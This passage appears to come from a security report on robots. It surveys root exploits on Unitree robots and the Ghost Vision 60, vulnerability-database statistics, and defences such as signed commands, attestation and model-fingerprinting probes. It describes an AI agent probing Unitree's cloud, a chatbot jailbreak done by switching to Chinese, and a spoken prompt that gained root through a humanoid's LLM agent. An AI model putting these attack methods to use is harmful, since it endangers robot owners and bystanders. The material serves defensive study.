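| Shark, 2026 | A certificate from one vacuum | Movement, cameras, maps and Wi-Fi passwords, with control shown on one other vacuum | Cloud fix on July 20, 2026 | None publicly known |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | One customer's credentials | Movement, cameras, microphones and maps on about 7,000 vacuums | Patches on February 8 and 10, 2026, though Azdoufal reported remaining flaws | None publicly known |
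| Energize Lab, 2026 | Weaknesses in the company's online service | Conversations, profiles, photographs and recordings across the fleet, with altered speech shown on one robot | Unclear | None publicly known |
| Unitree Go1, 2025 | A management key for the tunnel service | Movement, cameras and, with the factory password, the onboard computer | Key cancelled and service shut down in March 2025 | None confirmed |

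### Why one repair can protect every robot

A manufacturer can often repair a server-side flaw for the whole fleet at once because the faulty check runs on its own computers. In the invented fleet, the company would change the permissions so that each certificate worked only for its own robot. The server would apply the new rule to the next message from any of the 10,000 robots, including those whose owners never install updates. Unitree made a similar repair for its newer G1 humanoid in July 2026 by adding a missing ownership check to a cloud service that attackers could use as one step in a Bluetooth attack.

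This is an advantage over repairing the robots themselves. The Robotic Hacking Community launched a public database of robot flaws in December 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of the database's 255 robot-specific records had confirmed evidence of a fix.

The drawback is that owners have to wait for the manufacturer. While the Shark flaw was open, they could not correct the permissions themselves, though they could disconnect their vacuums from Wi-Fi and lose the remote features. Owners also can't easily check that a cloud repair works, as DJI's first statement showed.

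A repair also can't undo what an attacker has already done. If someone had copied a Wi-Fi password from a Shark vacuum, the password would still work after July 20, and any program they had installed as root might still be running. The owner would have to change the password and clean or replace the robot's software.

### From the robot back to the cloud

An attacker can also use a robot to attack its manufacturer's servers, because the robot holds credentials for them. The Spanish security company Alias Robotics explored this in 2025 with a Unitree G1.

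For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches recorded ten minutes of telemetry from a G1 robot on September 9, 2025, reading the messages before the robot encrypted them. Every 300 seconds, the G1 sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes to outside servers, which he describes as Chinese. The reports covered the robot's battery, orientation, joints, running programs, and memory and processor use. He found no notice to the user, no request for consent and no way to opt out.

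His report also describes the G1 as a "trojan horse" that sends out sound, images and maps, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The robot's internal software carried streams from its microphones, camera and laser scanner, and included software for sending video to the cloud. But in a shorter paper in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) concede that the limited inspection could not confirm that these channels were used for surveillance.

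The amount of data is also evidence against continuous video to the two telemetry servers. The G1 sent them 187,378 and 27,301 bytes in ten minutes, or about 3 kilobits per second in total, far too little for live video. Mayoral-Vilches also reports a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the first server, but at that rate it would have received about 77 megabytes in that time, so the figure probably describes short bursts. These totals exclude the robot's separate voice-chat connection, so they don't rule out the robot sending recordings another way.

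In the second part of the study, Alias Robotics installed an AI agent on the G1's computer. The agent used CAI, the company's framework for automated security testing, to look for ways into Unitree's cloud. It mapped the robot's outside connections and found a secret key that any program on the robot could read. It also found that the voice-chat program did not check the server's certificate, which would make a man-in-the-middle attack easier.

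The agent then tried to connect to the telemetry server without credentials, and the server refused. Its attempt to connect to the voice-chat server also failed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the agent prepared logins with the robot's own certificate, but that they withheld them for ethical reasons. They did not break into Unitree's cloud, change an update or send a command to another robot.

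The study therefore shows that an AI agent on a robot can find credentials and plan an attack, but the claim that it turned the robot into a weapon against the manufacturer is overstated. Alias Robotics also develops the kind of AI security tool that the full report recommends as a defence. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes the researchers' aim more modestly, as encouraging robotics companies to take security seriously.

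The withheld logins would have shown the most important thing, what Unitree's server would let the certificate do. If the certificate's permissions covered only that one G1, an attacker could have sent false reports about a robot they already controlled. If the permissions were as broad as Shark's, an attacker could have used one compromised G1 to get into many others. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the credentials are the same on every device. If so, the server could not use them to tell one robot from another. Whatever the permissions, an attacker would first have to run their own software on a G1.

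## How do attackers gain full permissions on the robot itself?

An attacker who wants to copy a robot's credentials, replace its programs or switch off its safety software usually needs to run code on it as root. Researchers have done this on several popular robots, often from Bluetooth range and without an account on the robot, and in one case just by talking to it.

### The usual pattern

Most of the flaws below combine three mistakes. An interface accepts input from anyone nearby, the service behind it runs as root, and that service acts on the input without checking it.

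One way attackers can gain full permissions is through Wi-Fi setup. A new robot isn't on the network yet, so the owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. A program on the robot then changes the network settings, which normally requires root on Linux. If the program inserts the password into a system command without checking it, an attacker can send a "password" that contains another command, and the robot will run that command as root. Security engineers call this command injection.

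These mistakes are easy to make. Setup has to work before the robot has any record of its owner. Running a service as root saves engineers from working out which permissions it needs. Developers also tend to assume that only their own app will send messages to the robot.

Fixing any one of these mistakes would limit the damage. A proper login would keep strangers out, and checking the input would stop the service from running it as commands. If the service had few permissions, an attacker who broke into it would need another flaw to reach the rest of the robot.

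### Becoming root, or starting as root

In the strict sense, privilege escalation means that someone with limited rights on a computer gains more. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a recent desktop example, a macOS flaw that let any local user become root. Anthropic's Claude models found the flaw, and a patch is available.

GCVE's *CVE-2020-10279* (2020) covers insecure operating-system defaults on MiR robots, which move goods around factories and warehouses. The record's category is incorrect default permissions, meaning the software ships with files that too many users can change. If a limited user adds a command to one of those files and root later runs it, that user can become root.

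In most of the Unitree flaws, the attacker never holds a limited account, because the vulnerable service already runs as root and the attacker's code therefore does too from the start. These flaws and privilege escalation both count as local permission attacks, but they need different repairs, because patching Linux against escalation wouldn't have stopped an attacker who started as root.

Escalation flaws will matter more if manufacturers stop giving these services root, since an attacker will then need such a flaw to gain it. Many may remain to be found. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the Claude models also found more than a hundred bugs in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The maintainers are patching them. Nobody has shown that these bugs work against a robot, but a robot that rarely receives Linux updates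 would keep them long after the patches came out.

### UniPwn: one key for every robot

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre, who had found the Go1's hidden tunnel, published UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth connection used to set up Wi-Fi on newer Unitree robots. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE RAS describes it as apparently the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

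The robots encrypted their setup messages, but they all used the same keys, which Makris had posted on X in July. The robot authorised any sender who supplied one fixed word encrypted with those keys. Anyone with the keys could then hide commands in the network name or password, and the robot would run them as root. The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range but didn't need an account, the owner's help or prior access.

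The flaw affected both robot dogs and humanoids because the models share software. According to NVD (2025), NIST's vulnerability database, all Unitree models use firmware from a single codebase, MIT Cheetah. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that Alias Robotics also gained root access to a G1 from Bluetooth range in its own tests.

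BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* lists four CVEs for UniPwn, with severity scores from 4.7 to 8.2. The attack combines several weaknesses to get root, so someone who looked up only the lowest score would badly underestimate it.

The people who discovered UniPwn called it "wormable", meaning that a malicious program could use it to copy itself from one robot to the next. A compromised robot could use its own Bluetooth radio to find nearby robots and infect them without human help, because the shared keys work on every affected robot.

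This is plausible, but Makris and Finisterre's published proof of concept only rebooted a robot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) rates the main flaw as not automatable, without giving a reason, which seems to conflict with the finders' description. Distance may partly explain the rating, since a Bluetooth worm can spread only when robots are close to each other. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says that real spread would also depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots. A warehouse full of G1s would be at much greater risk than a single Go2 in someone's house.

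Makris also warned that an attacker could add a program to the robot's startup routine that steals data and blocks new firmware, so the owner couldn't rely on an ordinary update to remove it.

The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published their findings after the company stopped replying in July. On September 29, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network until the fixes were released. Makris was particularly worried that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2. He said the researchers had tried to warn the force before publishing but got no answer.

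### Ten flaws in one robot dog

UniPwn concerned a single feature. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) examined the whole Go2 system, including the robot, its phone app, its cloud service and its hardware ports, and reported ten flaws.

| Flaw | Access needed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| All robots use the same setup key | Bluetooth range | The ability to read and forge setup messages |
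| The opening message never changes | Bluetooth range and the shared key | Acceptance as an authorised phone |
| Only the shared key protects the Wi-Fi password | Bluetooth range | The password of the owner's network |
| The phone app accepts any server certificate | A position between the phone and the cloud | Account tokens and control messages |
| All robots have the same factory password for remote login | The same local network | A command line on the robot |
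| The chatbot's safety rules are weaker in Chinese | A conversation with the robot | Insults and unsafe dialogue |
| The phone app relays commands from other apps | A malicious app on the owner's phone | Control of movement |
| The cloud accepts the first person to claim a robot | Bluetooth range of a new or reset robot | Ownership of the robot in Unitree's cloud |
| The cloud barely checks requests to remove an owner | A copied request or a compromised phone app | The power to lock the owner out |
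| The USB port gives open access to the firmware | A cable | The ability to read and replace all the software |

The factory password and the USB port are the most direct ways to take over the onboard computer. Huang and colleagues write that someone who logged in with the factory password could replace control programs, disable safety systems and leave a permanent backdoor. Several other flaws would help an attacker get that access. For example, a person outside a house could recover the Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth, join the network and log in to the robot.

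Huang and colleagues overstate the novelty of their findings by describing all ten flaws as previously undocumented. Makris and Finisterre had published the shared key and the fixed opening message months earlier. The new study is more useful for showing how many separate weaknesses one product can have, and how few of them involve AI.

The only AI flaw was that the chatbot refused inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unfiltered role-play. Huang and colleagues suggest that switching languages could also cause unsafe movement, but their example involves only speech. They argue that even a perfectly aligned model can't make up for weak logins and open ports, and the other nine flaws support this well.

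According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), attackers could also obtain the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates, alter an update, and have the robot trust it. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on February 26, 2026. An attacker would still need a way to deliver the altered update, such as the USB port or a compromised download.

### Robot messages and shared programs

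The Go2's app lets owners assemble simple programs from blocks and assign them to a button on a handheld controller. The robot turned these programs into Python code and ran them as root, which is far more permission than a program for sitting or dancing needs. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two ways to abuse this feature. Laflamme and a fellow researcher, Ruikai, found the first in two days and later found the second.

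CVE-2026-27509, a flaw in the Go2 robot, was published in February 2026. The robot's programs exchange messages through DDS, the messaging system that ROS 2 normally uses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, the service that received owners' programs did not check who had sent them. Anyone on the same local network could send the robot a program and assign it to a button. When someone pressed the button, the program ran as root. The assignment survived a restart, so the attacker could leave before anyone pressed the button.

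CVE-2026-27510 involves the phone app, which stored the owner's programs on the phone and sent them to the robot. The robot did not check whether anyone had altered them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27510 Detail*, someone with access to the phone could change a stored program, or an attacker could share a malicious program in the app's community marketplace. If an owner imported and ran that program, the robot would run the attacker's code as root.

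The marketplace flaw has a lower severity score (6.4) than the flaw that requires local network access (8.5), but it seems more worrying because the attacker can be anywhere and owners install the program themselves. Both attacks need a person to run the program, which may be why CISA, in MITRE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026), rated the local-network attack as not automatable, although it rated the technical impact as total.

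Laflamme and Ruikai reported the DDS flaw on October 30, 2025, and Unitree asked them to test it on newer firmware. The attack no longer worked on their consumer robot because Unitree had blocked the messages it depended on. But the underlying service still ran unchecked code as root, and later that day the researchers found the phone-app route to it.

Unitree released firmware 1.1.13 on February 24, 2026 and introduced stricter reviews of marketplace programs. Laflamme expects the DDS flaw to remain in the Go2 EDU, the education and research version, because of its customers' needs. Laboratories buy the EDU so that their own software can command the robot, so requiring a login or using a separate network may suit them better than closing the interface.

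Unitree handled these reports much better than it handled UniPwn. It opened an official reporting programme in November 2025, and Laflamme praised its security team for replying promptly. In one serious lapse, however, someone passed the confidential report outside the company, and a researcher who didn't know it was confidential posted it on X months before the patch.

### UniBLEed: from Bluetooth to the cloud and back

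On August 27, 2026, Laflamme published UniBLEed, which describes two more ways to gain root on a Unitree robot, this time the G1 EDU humanoid. Both reach the computer that controls how the robot walks.

CVE-2026-76640 starts over Bluetooth. UniPwn relied on one key for every robot, but each G1 had its own key, which an attacker had to obtain separately. The robot sent an encrypted copy of this key to any nearby device, even one that had not paired with it. In theory this was safe because only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the copy.

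But the cloud service decrypted it for anyone with a Unitree account. The service checked that the account was valid, but not whether it belonged to the robot's owner, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The same authorisation failure exposed whole fleets of vacuums, but here the attacker also had to be near the robot.

With the key, the attacker could use the robot's Wi-Fi setup functions. The program that ran them had a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than fits in the space reserved for it and overwrites the memory next to it. Laflamme used the error to run his own code as root.

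INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as needing no pairing or credentials and covers firmware up to version 1.5.2. The attacker did need a Unitree account, but accounts were free.

An attacker can exploit the other flaw, CVE-2026-76639, from the local network. The G1's chatbot accepts documents that add to its knowledge. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that the upload service barely checked the file's name, so an attacker could place a file in a folder trusted by a different service, which ran it as root. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates this flaw's severity at 8.7, higher than the 7.7 for the Bluetooth attack.

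The two flaws are independent, but Laflamme combined them in his demonstration. Linux places programs at random positions in memory to make errors like buffer overflows harder to exploit. He used the chatbot flaw to find the right position, which made the Bluetooth attack reliable. A flaw that looks hard to reach is therefore still worth fixing, because it may make another attack work.

Laflamme called this attack wormable too, and tested the spread on two G1s in the same room. The test is better evidence than a theoretical argument, but it doesn't show how far a worm would spread in a building with many moving robots running different firmware. The attack depended on Unitree's cloud to decrypt each new robot's key, so Unitree could stop the spread from its own servers. Unitree couldn't stop UniPwn this way because an infected robot already held the keys to all the others.

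Laflamme discovered the problem in May, and Unitree repaired the cloud service by adding an ownership check between July 1 and August 6, 2026, according to his timeline, which Paganini quotes. The check blocks the attack in the form Laflamme demonstrated. According to The Hacker News, an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Someone who collected keys before the repair, or who steals the owner's account, may therefore still be able to attack the robot.

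Fixing the errors on the robot itself requires new firmware. When Laflamme published, The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on September 1. This version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this.

According to Laflamme, an attacker with root could, among other things, spy through the cameras and microphones, alter the robot's AI models and disable collision detection. He did not report testing all of these or harming anyone, but root access makes them realistic. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), so a collision could badly injure a child.

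### When the model itself is the way in

The chatbot flaw in UniBLEed was in the software that handled uploads and didn't involve fooling the model. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao gained root on a Unitree humanoid through the model itself, using a single sentence.

A language-model agent can call tools, which are programs that carry out actions for it, such as moving an arm or looking up the weather. If one of these tools can run code as root, the account with full permissions on the robot's computer, then anyone who can persuade the model by speaking to the robot can have code run as root. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

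This attack follows the usual pattern, with a microphone in place of the Bluetooth interface. The robot listens to anyone nearby, the agent's tools have root access, and nothing adequately checks the model's calls to them. Spoken input is much harder to check, though. A program can reject a Wi-Fi password that contains a command because passwords have a known format, but a robot meant to follow spoken instructions can't reject every sentence that contains an instruction.

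Limiting the tools is therefore safer than relying on the model to refuse. Huang and colleagues manipulated the Go2's chatbot into producing insults, whereas Qu and colleagues gained root access by manipulating the humanoid's agent.

If the agent relies on a cloud model, an attacker who has hijacked the cloud side can call the same tools without manipulating the model. Similarly, an attacker who takes over a LeRobot server can run code on the robots connected to it.

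Besides the agent, the talk covered flaws in Bluetooth, long-range radio and video connections, according to the programme from the Chaos Computer Club, which organises the congress. The programme also lists a cloud flaw that let the researchers take over any G1 connected to the internet. The researchers also unlocked movements that Unitree's firmware blocks on cheaper models such as the G1 AIR. Unitree may have blocked these movements for commercial reasons, but attackers could tamper with a safety limit in the same software in the same way.

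### Vision 60: full control without root

An attacker can be dangerous without root. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a rugged robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) described three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app.

The most basic flaw was that the robot's administration page had no login. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the page, watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and trigger its emergency stop. Attackers did not need to escalate their permissions because the page already let them do everything an operator could.

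One of the other two flaws could let someone with a modified app join a session unnoticed while the legitimate operator was still connected. The other could let an attacker on the local network use a man-in-the-middle attack to disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. INCIBE reported no fix for any of the three flaws and listed none of them as exploited.

This kind of control is narrower than root access. The advisory doesn't describe a way to replace the robot's programs, so an attacker might lose control after leaving the Wi-Fi network. But a person standing in front of the robot is in about as much danger either way. A security tool that looked only for new root processes would miss the attack, because the robot would be running its normal software and receiving normal commands.

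ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) describes an earlier serious flaw in the Vision 60, which affects older firmware and has a severity score of 9.8. According to the entry, people can connect to the robot over the mobile phone network as well as Wi-Fi.

### How common are these flaws?

The Robotic Hacking Community launched its database on December 2, 2026, with help from the security company VicOne. The database covers publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, describes VicOne's researchers as the organisers of the community's Robotic Hacking Village.

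Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the community's first analysis, which used data up to November 16. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) described flaws that attackers could exploit over a network or from nearby. Only eight required physical access. The remaining 229 probably include many flaws that attackers can use only after getting an account or a program onto the machine, since standard severity scores put these in a separate category. If so, most true escalation flaws would be in that group.

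Most of the records behind the 79.1% figure do not concern robots. Of the 255 robot-specific records, attackers could exploit 167, or 65.5%, over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, though it stresses that this is its own assessment and not a count of attacks.

About half of the robot records (127) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 flaws may also have been fixed. The manufacturer may not have announced the fix, or nobody may have tested it, as with the G1's September firmware.

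The counts are even less informative about real attacks. A record shows that someone found a flaw and published it, but not how many robots have the flaw, how many of those an attacker could reach, or whether anyone has tried. A single record might cover a few laboratory robots or a million vacuums, and one attack can account for several records, as UniPwn does with its four CVE numbers.

The records also depend on which robots researchers choose to study. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum, in an article carried by IEEE RAS, that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. A costly industrial robot may have few records because it is secure or because hardly anyone outside its manufacturer has taken one apart. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) presented an older archive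 that includes ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, so its total isn't directly comparable with the new archive's.

Estimating the risk of a real attack would require different data, such as incident reports from owners and logs from robots in use. The official assessments of UniPwn's main flaw and the Go2's DDS flaw list only a proof of concept. That is reassuring about past attacks, but an attacker who gained root could delete the robot's logs.

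## How can a robot check that it is talking to the right server and model?

A robot can check the identity of the server it is connected to, whether a command arrived unaltered and on time, which software the server is running, and whether the answers resemble the expected model's. It needs several of these checks because an attack that defeats one may still be caught by another.

### Certificates for both sides

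When a robot connects to a server, the server presents a certificate, a file that links its name to a public key. An organisation the robot already trusts has signed the certificate. The server then signs data from the new connection with the matching private key, which it keeps secret, and the robot checks this second signature with the public key. Anyone can copy the certificate, but they can't produce the second signature without the private key.

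Web browsers check servers this way too, but this doesn't verify who is connecting to the server. In mutual authentication, the robot also presents a certificate and signs with its own private key. A stranger then can't pose as a robot to send false images or probe the server's software for flaws. With this check, only someone who held a robot's key could have exploited the flaw in LeRobot's policy server.

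Each robot needs its own key, rather than shared credentials like those Mayoral-Vilches reported on the Unitree G1. The key is safest in a small security chip that uses it to sign data but never releases it. An attacker with root could still make the chip sign data, but only while they had access to that robot.

Mutual authentication doesn't help against an intruder on the server, who can use the server's own key. It also covers only one connection, but a command may travel over several. In Nagaraja and colleagues' threat model, for instance, the robot can authenticate the edge server but not the cloud service behind it.

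### Signed commands with a counter and an expiry time

A signature on the command itself stays with it through every server. The sender computes the signature from the exact contents of the command and a private key. The robot needs only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so someone who takes a robot apart and copies this key can't use it to command the rest of the fleet.

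A valid signature doesn't show that a command is recent. Nagaraja and colleagues assume that an attacker on the network can replay messages by recording genuine ones and sending them again later. An order to move forward may be safe the first time but dangerous a minute later if someone has stepped in the way. The sender therefore adds an expiry time and a counter that goes up with every command, and the signature covers both.

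Suppose robot 42 last accepted command 117. The server signs a new message: "Robot 42, command 118, move forward 1 metre, expires at 10:00:05." It arrives at 10:00:03, and the robot makes four checks:

1. The signature matches the contents.
2. The message names robot 42.
3. The counter is higher than 117.
4. The expiry time has not passed.

The robot then records 118 as the last command it accepted, and moves. The table shows what happens if an attacker interferes.

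| What the attacker does | Which check fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Changes "1 metre" to "5 metres" | Signature | The contents no longer match it |
| Records the command and sends it again at 10:00:04 | Counter | The robot has already accepted 118 |
| Blocks the command and delivers it at 10:02 | Expiry time | The counter is still new, but the command is too old |
| Sends the command to robot 43 | Robot's name | The message names robot 42 |

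The attacker can't fix the counter or the expiry time, because changing either would break the signature.

The robot has to store the counter where a restart won't erase it. It also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who could set the clock back could make the robot accept an expired command. The time limit must also suit the task. In *LocalNav*, a query to the cloud model took almost 11 seconds on average, so a robot that allowed only one second from its request would reject nearly every plan.

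The robot can send a fresh random number with each request and require the server to include it in the signed reply. It can then reject late replies using a simple timer, without relying on its clock's date and time. The server could also sign a digest of the images and text it received. A digest is a short value computed from data that changes if anyone alters the data. The robot could compare the signed digest with a digest of what it sent to detect whether an attacker had removed an obstacle from the outgoing message.

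If the cloud service holds the private key used to sign commands, anyone who controls the service can sign them too. In the Shark case, the malicious command came through the manufacturer's genuine service. The vacuum could have rejected it if the owner's phone had to sign every command, but the owner would then need a way to replace a lost phone, and attackers would target the replacement process instead.

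Signatures can't show that a message is true, either. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes an attacker who gets into a robot through a tampered ROS 2 package, changes its control signals and replaces its outgoing telemetry with false data. The attacker needs neither root access nor stolen credentials for SROS 2, the security tools for ROS 2. Gong and colleagues point out that an attacker can also get in through the tools themselves, for example with a malicious SROS 2 package.

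### Attestation: which software is the server running?

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software a computer is running. It can help with the problem that certificates leave open, a genuine server running an attacker's software. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) sets out the basic exchange. If the robot is checking a server, it works like this:

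1. The robot sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
2. Protected hardware in the server measures the software by computing a digest of it, then signs the digest together with the challenge.
3. The server sends this signed report to the robot.
4. The robot checks the signature and the challenge, and compares the digest with a list of approved values.

The challenge stops an attacker from reusing a report the server made before the break-in. The signing key has to be out of reach of the server's ordinary software, including anything running as root. Otherwise, an intruder could sign a false report.

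In a cloud server, a chain of signatures links this key to the maker of the processor, so the robot is trusting a company such as Intel or AMD as well as the server's operator. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence also depends on how well the maker built the protected hardware and how current the approved values are. A robot company would have to keep updating its list of approved values, because every update to the server produces a new digest, and a robot with an old list would refuse to talk to a legitimate server.

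Attestation shows what software the server loaded. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains that it guarantees nothing about what the computer does afterwards. An attestation report on a vulnerable LeRobot server would have correctly confirmed that the server was running genuine LeRobot software, but that software contained the flaw. An attacker could then have used the flaw to break in without changing the files that the hardware had measured.

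The robot also can't take back what it sends after a successful check. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) calls this a general limitation of attestation and an open research problem. A robot could repeat the check every few minutes to limit how many images of someone's home it sends to a server whose software has changed.

A manufacturer could also use attestation to check its robots for altered firmware. *ESAU* (2026) proposes a way to check groups of connected devices through a cloud service that the owner doesn't fully trust. The owner supplies a fresh number, the devices reply within a time limit, and the service compares their firmware with approved versions. The owner can then check whether the service has forged a device's status. The method is for connected devices in general, not robots specifically.

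### Confidential computing and what it costs

Attestation is more useful if the server's operator can't tamper with the software after the check. Confidential computing runs software in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates. The processor encrypts this environment's memory, so even root on the surrounding system shouldn't be able to read it. Intel's version for cloud servers is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

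Large models also need GPUs, the chips that do most of their calculations. NVIDIA's GPU protection works only with a protected environment on the CPU, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The robot therefore needs evidence about both chips, and evidence that they belong to the same machine.

The protection can have little effect on performance. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its throughput (work done per second), but standard set-ups lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection is secure. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs. Running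 a model entirely on protected processors reduced throughput by under 10% and increased delay by under 20%.

The lowest figures may be optimistic for robots, because a busy server spreads some of the overhead over many requests, while a single robot sends one at a time. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on H100 and H200 GPUs was high for small inputs and small batches. Asad and Grunseid also saw high losses when the input was long and the output short, as when a robot sends images and a long prompt and gets back a brief plan. But much of that loss comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which a VLA that fits on one GPU would avoid.

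For a robot, the added delay matters more than the lost throughput. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, the protection lengthened each step of text generation from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds in a slow configuration, and from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds in a fast one. If a plan took 100 steps, the robot would wait about 0.4 seconds longer in the slow configuration and about 0.01 seconds longer in the fast one. Either delay is tolerable when planning how to fetch a cup. Attestation would add more time, which the study did not measure.

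### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open a server can defeat these protections with equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe placing a device between a server's processor and its memory to read the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled output, and these repetitions revealed secrets.

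Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with a fully trusted, up-to-date status. With that key, an attacker can sign a convincing report for software running with no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Another attack published that year, Battering RAM, used a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop it.

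An attacker could extract a key from a server they had bought, so guards at the cloud provider's data centre wouldn't prevent them from forging an attestation report. But the attacker's server would lack the provider's private key, so a robot that also checked certificates would reject it. The robot should therefore require both checks, and the attestation report should include the public key that the server is using for the connection.

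Intel and AMD both consider these attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the new research doesn't change the company's position on physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation. A full fix would require new encryption hardware in the processor, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for that hardware isn't realistic.

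According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs*, AMD's processors are somewhat better protected against TEE.fail because a separate chip signs their attestation reports. But TEE.fail can still leak keys that software uses inside the protected environment, and Battering RAM can get around AMD's measurements. The paper also notes that both attacks require the machine's owner to be malicious, so breaking into a server remotely isn't enough.

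Intel and AMD's position is reasonable if the model runs in a well-guarded data centre and the main worry is a remote hacker. It is much less reassuring for an edge server in a factory, where many people could open the cabinet.

Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure location, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. In a statement on the earlier attacks, Intel (2025) suggests that owners identify the machines they control during attestation. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. Each of these measures again requires the robot to trust whoever runs the server, at least to keep intruders away from the hardware.

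Some attacks on attestation don't need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP, derive their signing keys. An attacker who controlled such a server and could change its firmware could forge a report for any firmware version. For remote robots, this is a more serious problem than a physical attack, because someone who hijacked the server over the network might be able to do it. A cautious robot maker could have its robots reject reports from Milan processors.

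### Testing the model through its answers

Many robots use a commercial model through an interface that returns only text. The robot can still send test questions, called probes, and compare the answers with those it expects. Models differ in wording, knowledge and mistakes, which together form a kind of fingerprint.

Suppose a robot sends 20 probes and passes the model if at least 18 answers match. The genuine model matches 98% of the time, and a substitute matches 70% of the time. If the answers are independent, the chance of exactly *k* matches is C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where *p* is the match rate and C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* probes out of 20. Adding the chances of 18, 19 and 20 matches gives the chance of passing. The genuine model fails about 0.7% of the time, and the substitute passes about 3.5% of the time.

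At those error rates, a fleet of 1,000 robots that ran the test daily would have about seven false alarms a day. Robots could repeat a failed test and raise the alarm only after a second failure. The genuine model would then set off the alarm about once in 20,000 tries, and the robots would still catch the substitute 93% of the time.

Partial substitution is much harder to catch. If an attacker's model answered a random 10% of requests, the overall match rate would be 95.2%, and the mixture would pass the test about 93% of the time. An attacker who recognised the probes could pass even more often by sending them all to the genuine model. Probes should therefore change often and look like the robot's normal requests.

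Researchers have built better tests, mainly to catch companies that charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, which resell access to other companies' models. Each audit sent 250 requests, 50 for each of five probes, and compared the answers with a stored fingerprint. Across 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute, drawn from 16 models, the test clearly separated every substitute from the genuine model, even when both came from the same family. In every pairing, though, the substitute answered all the requests.

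*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses partial substitution. The auditor runs their own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each answer would be from that copy. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all answers more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for any shift across the batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unusual. An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and two to eight minutes on a GPU.

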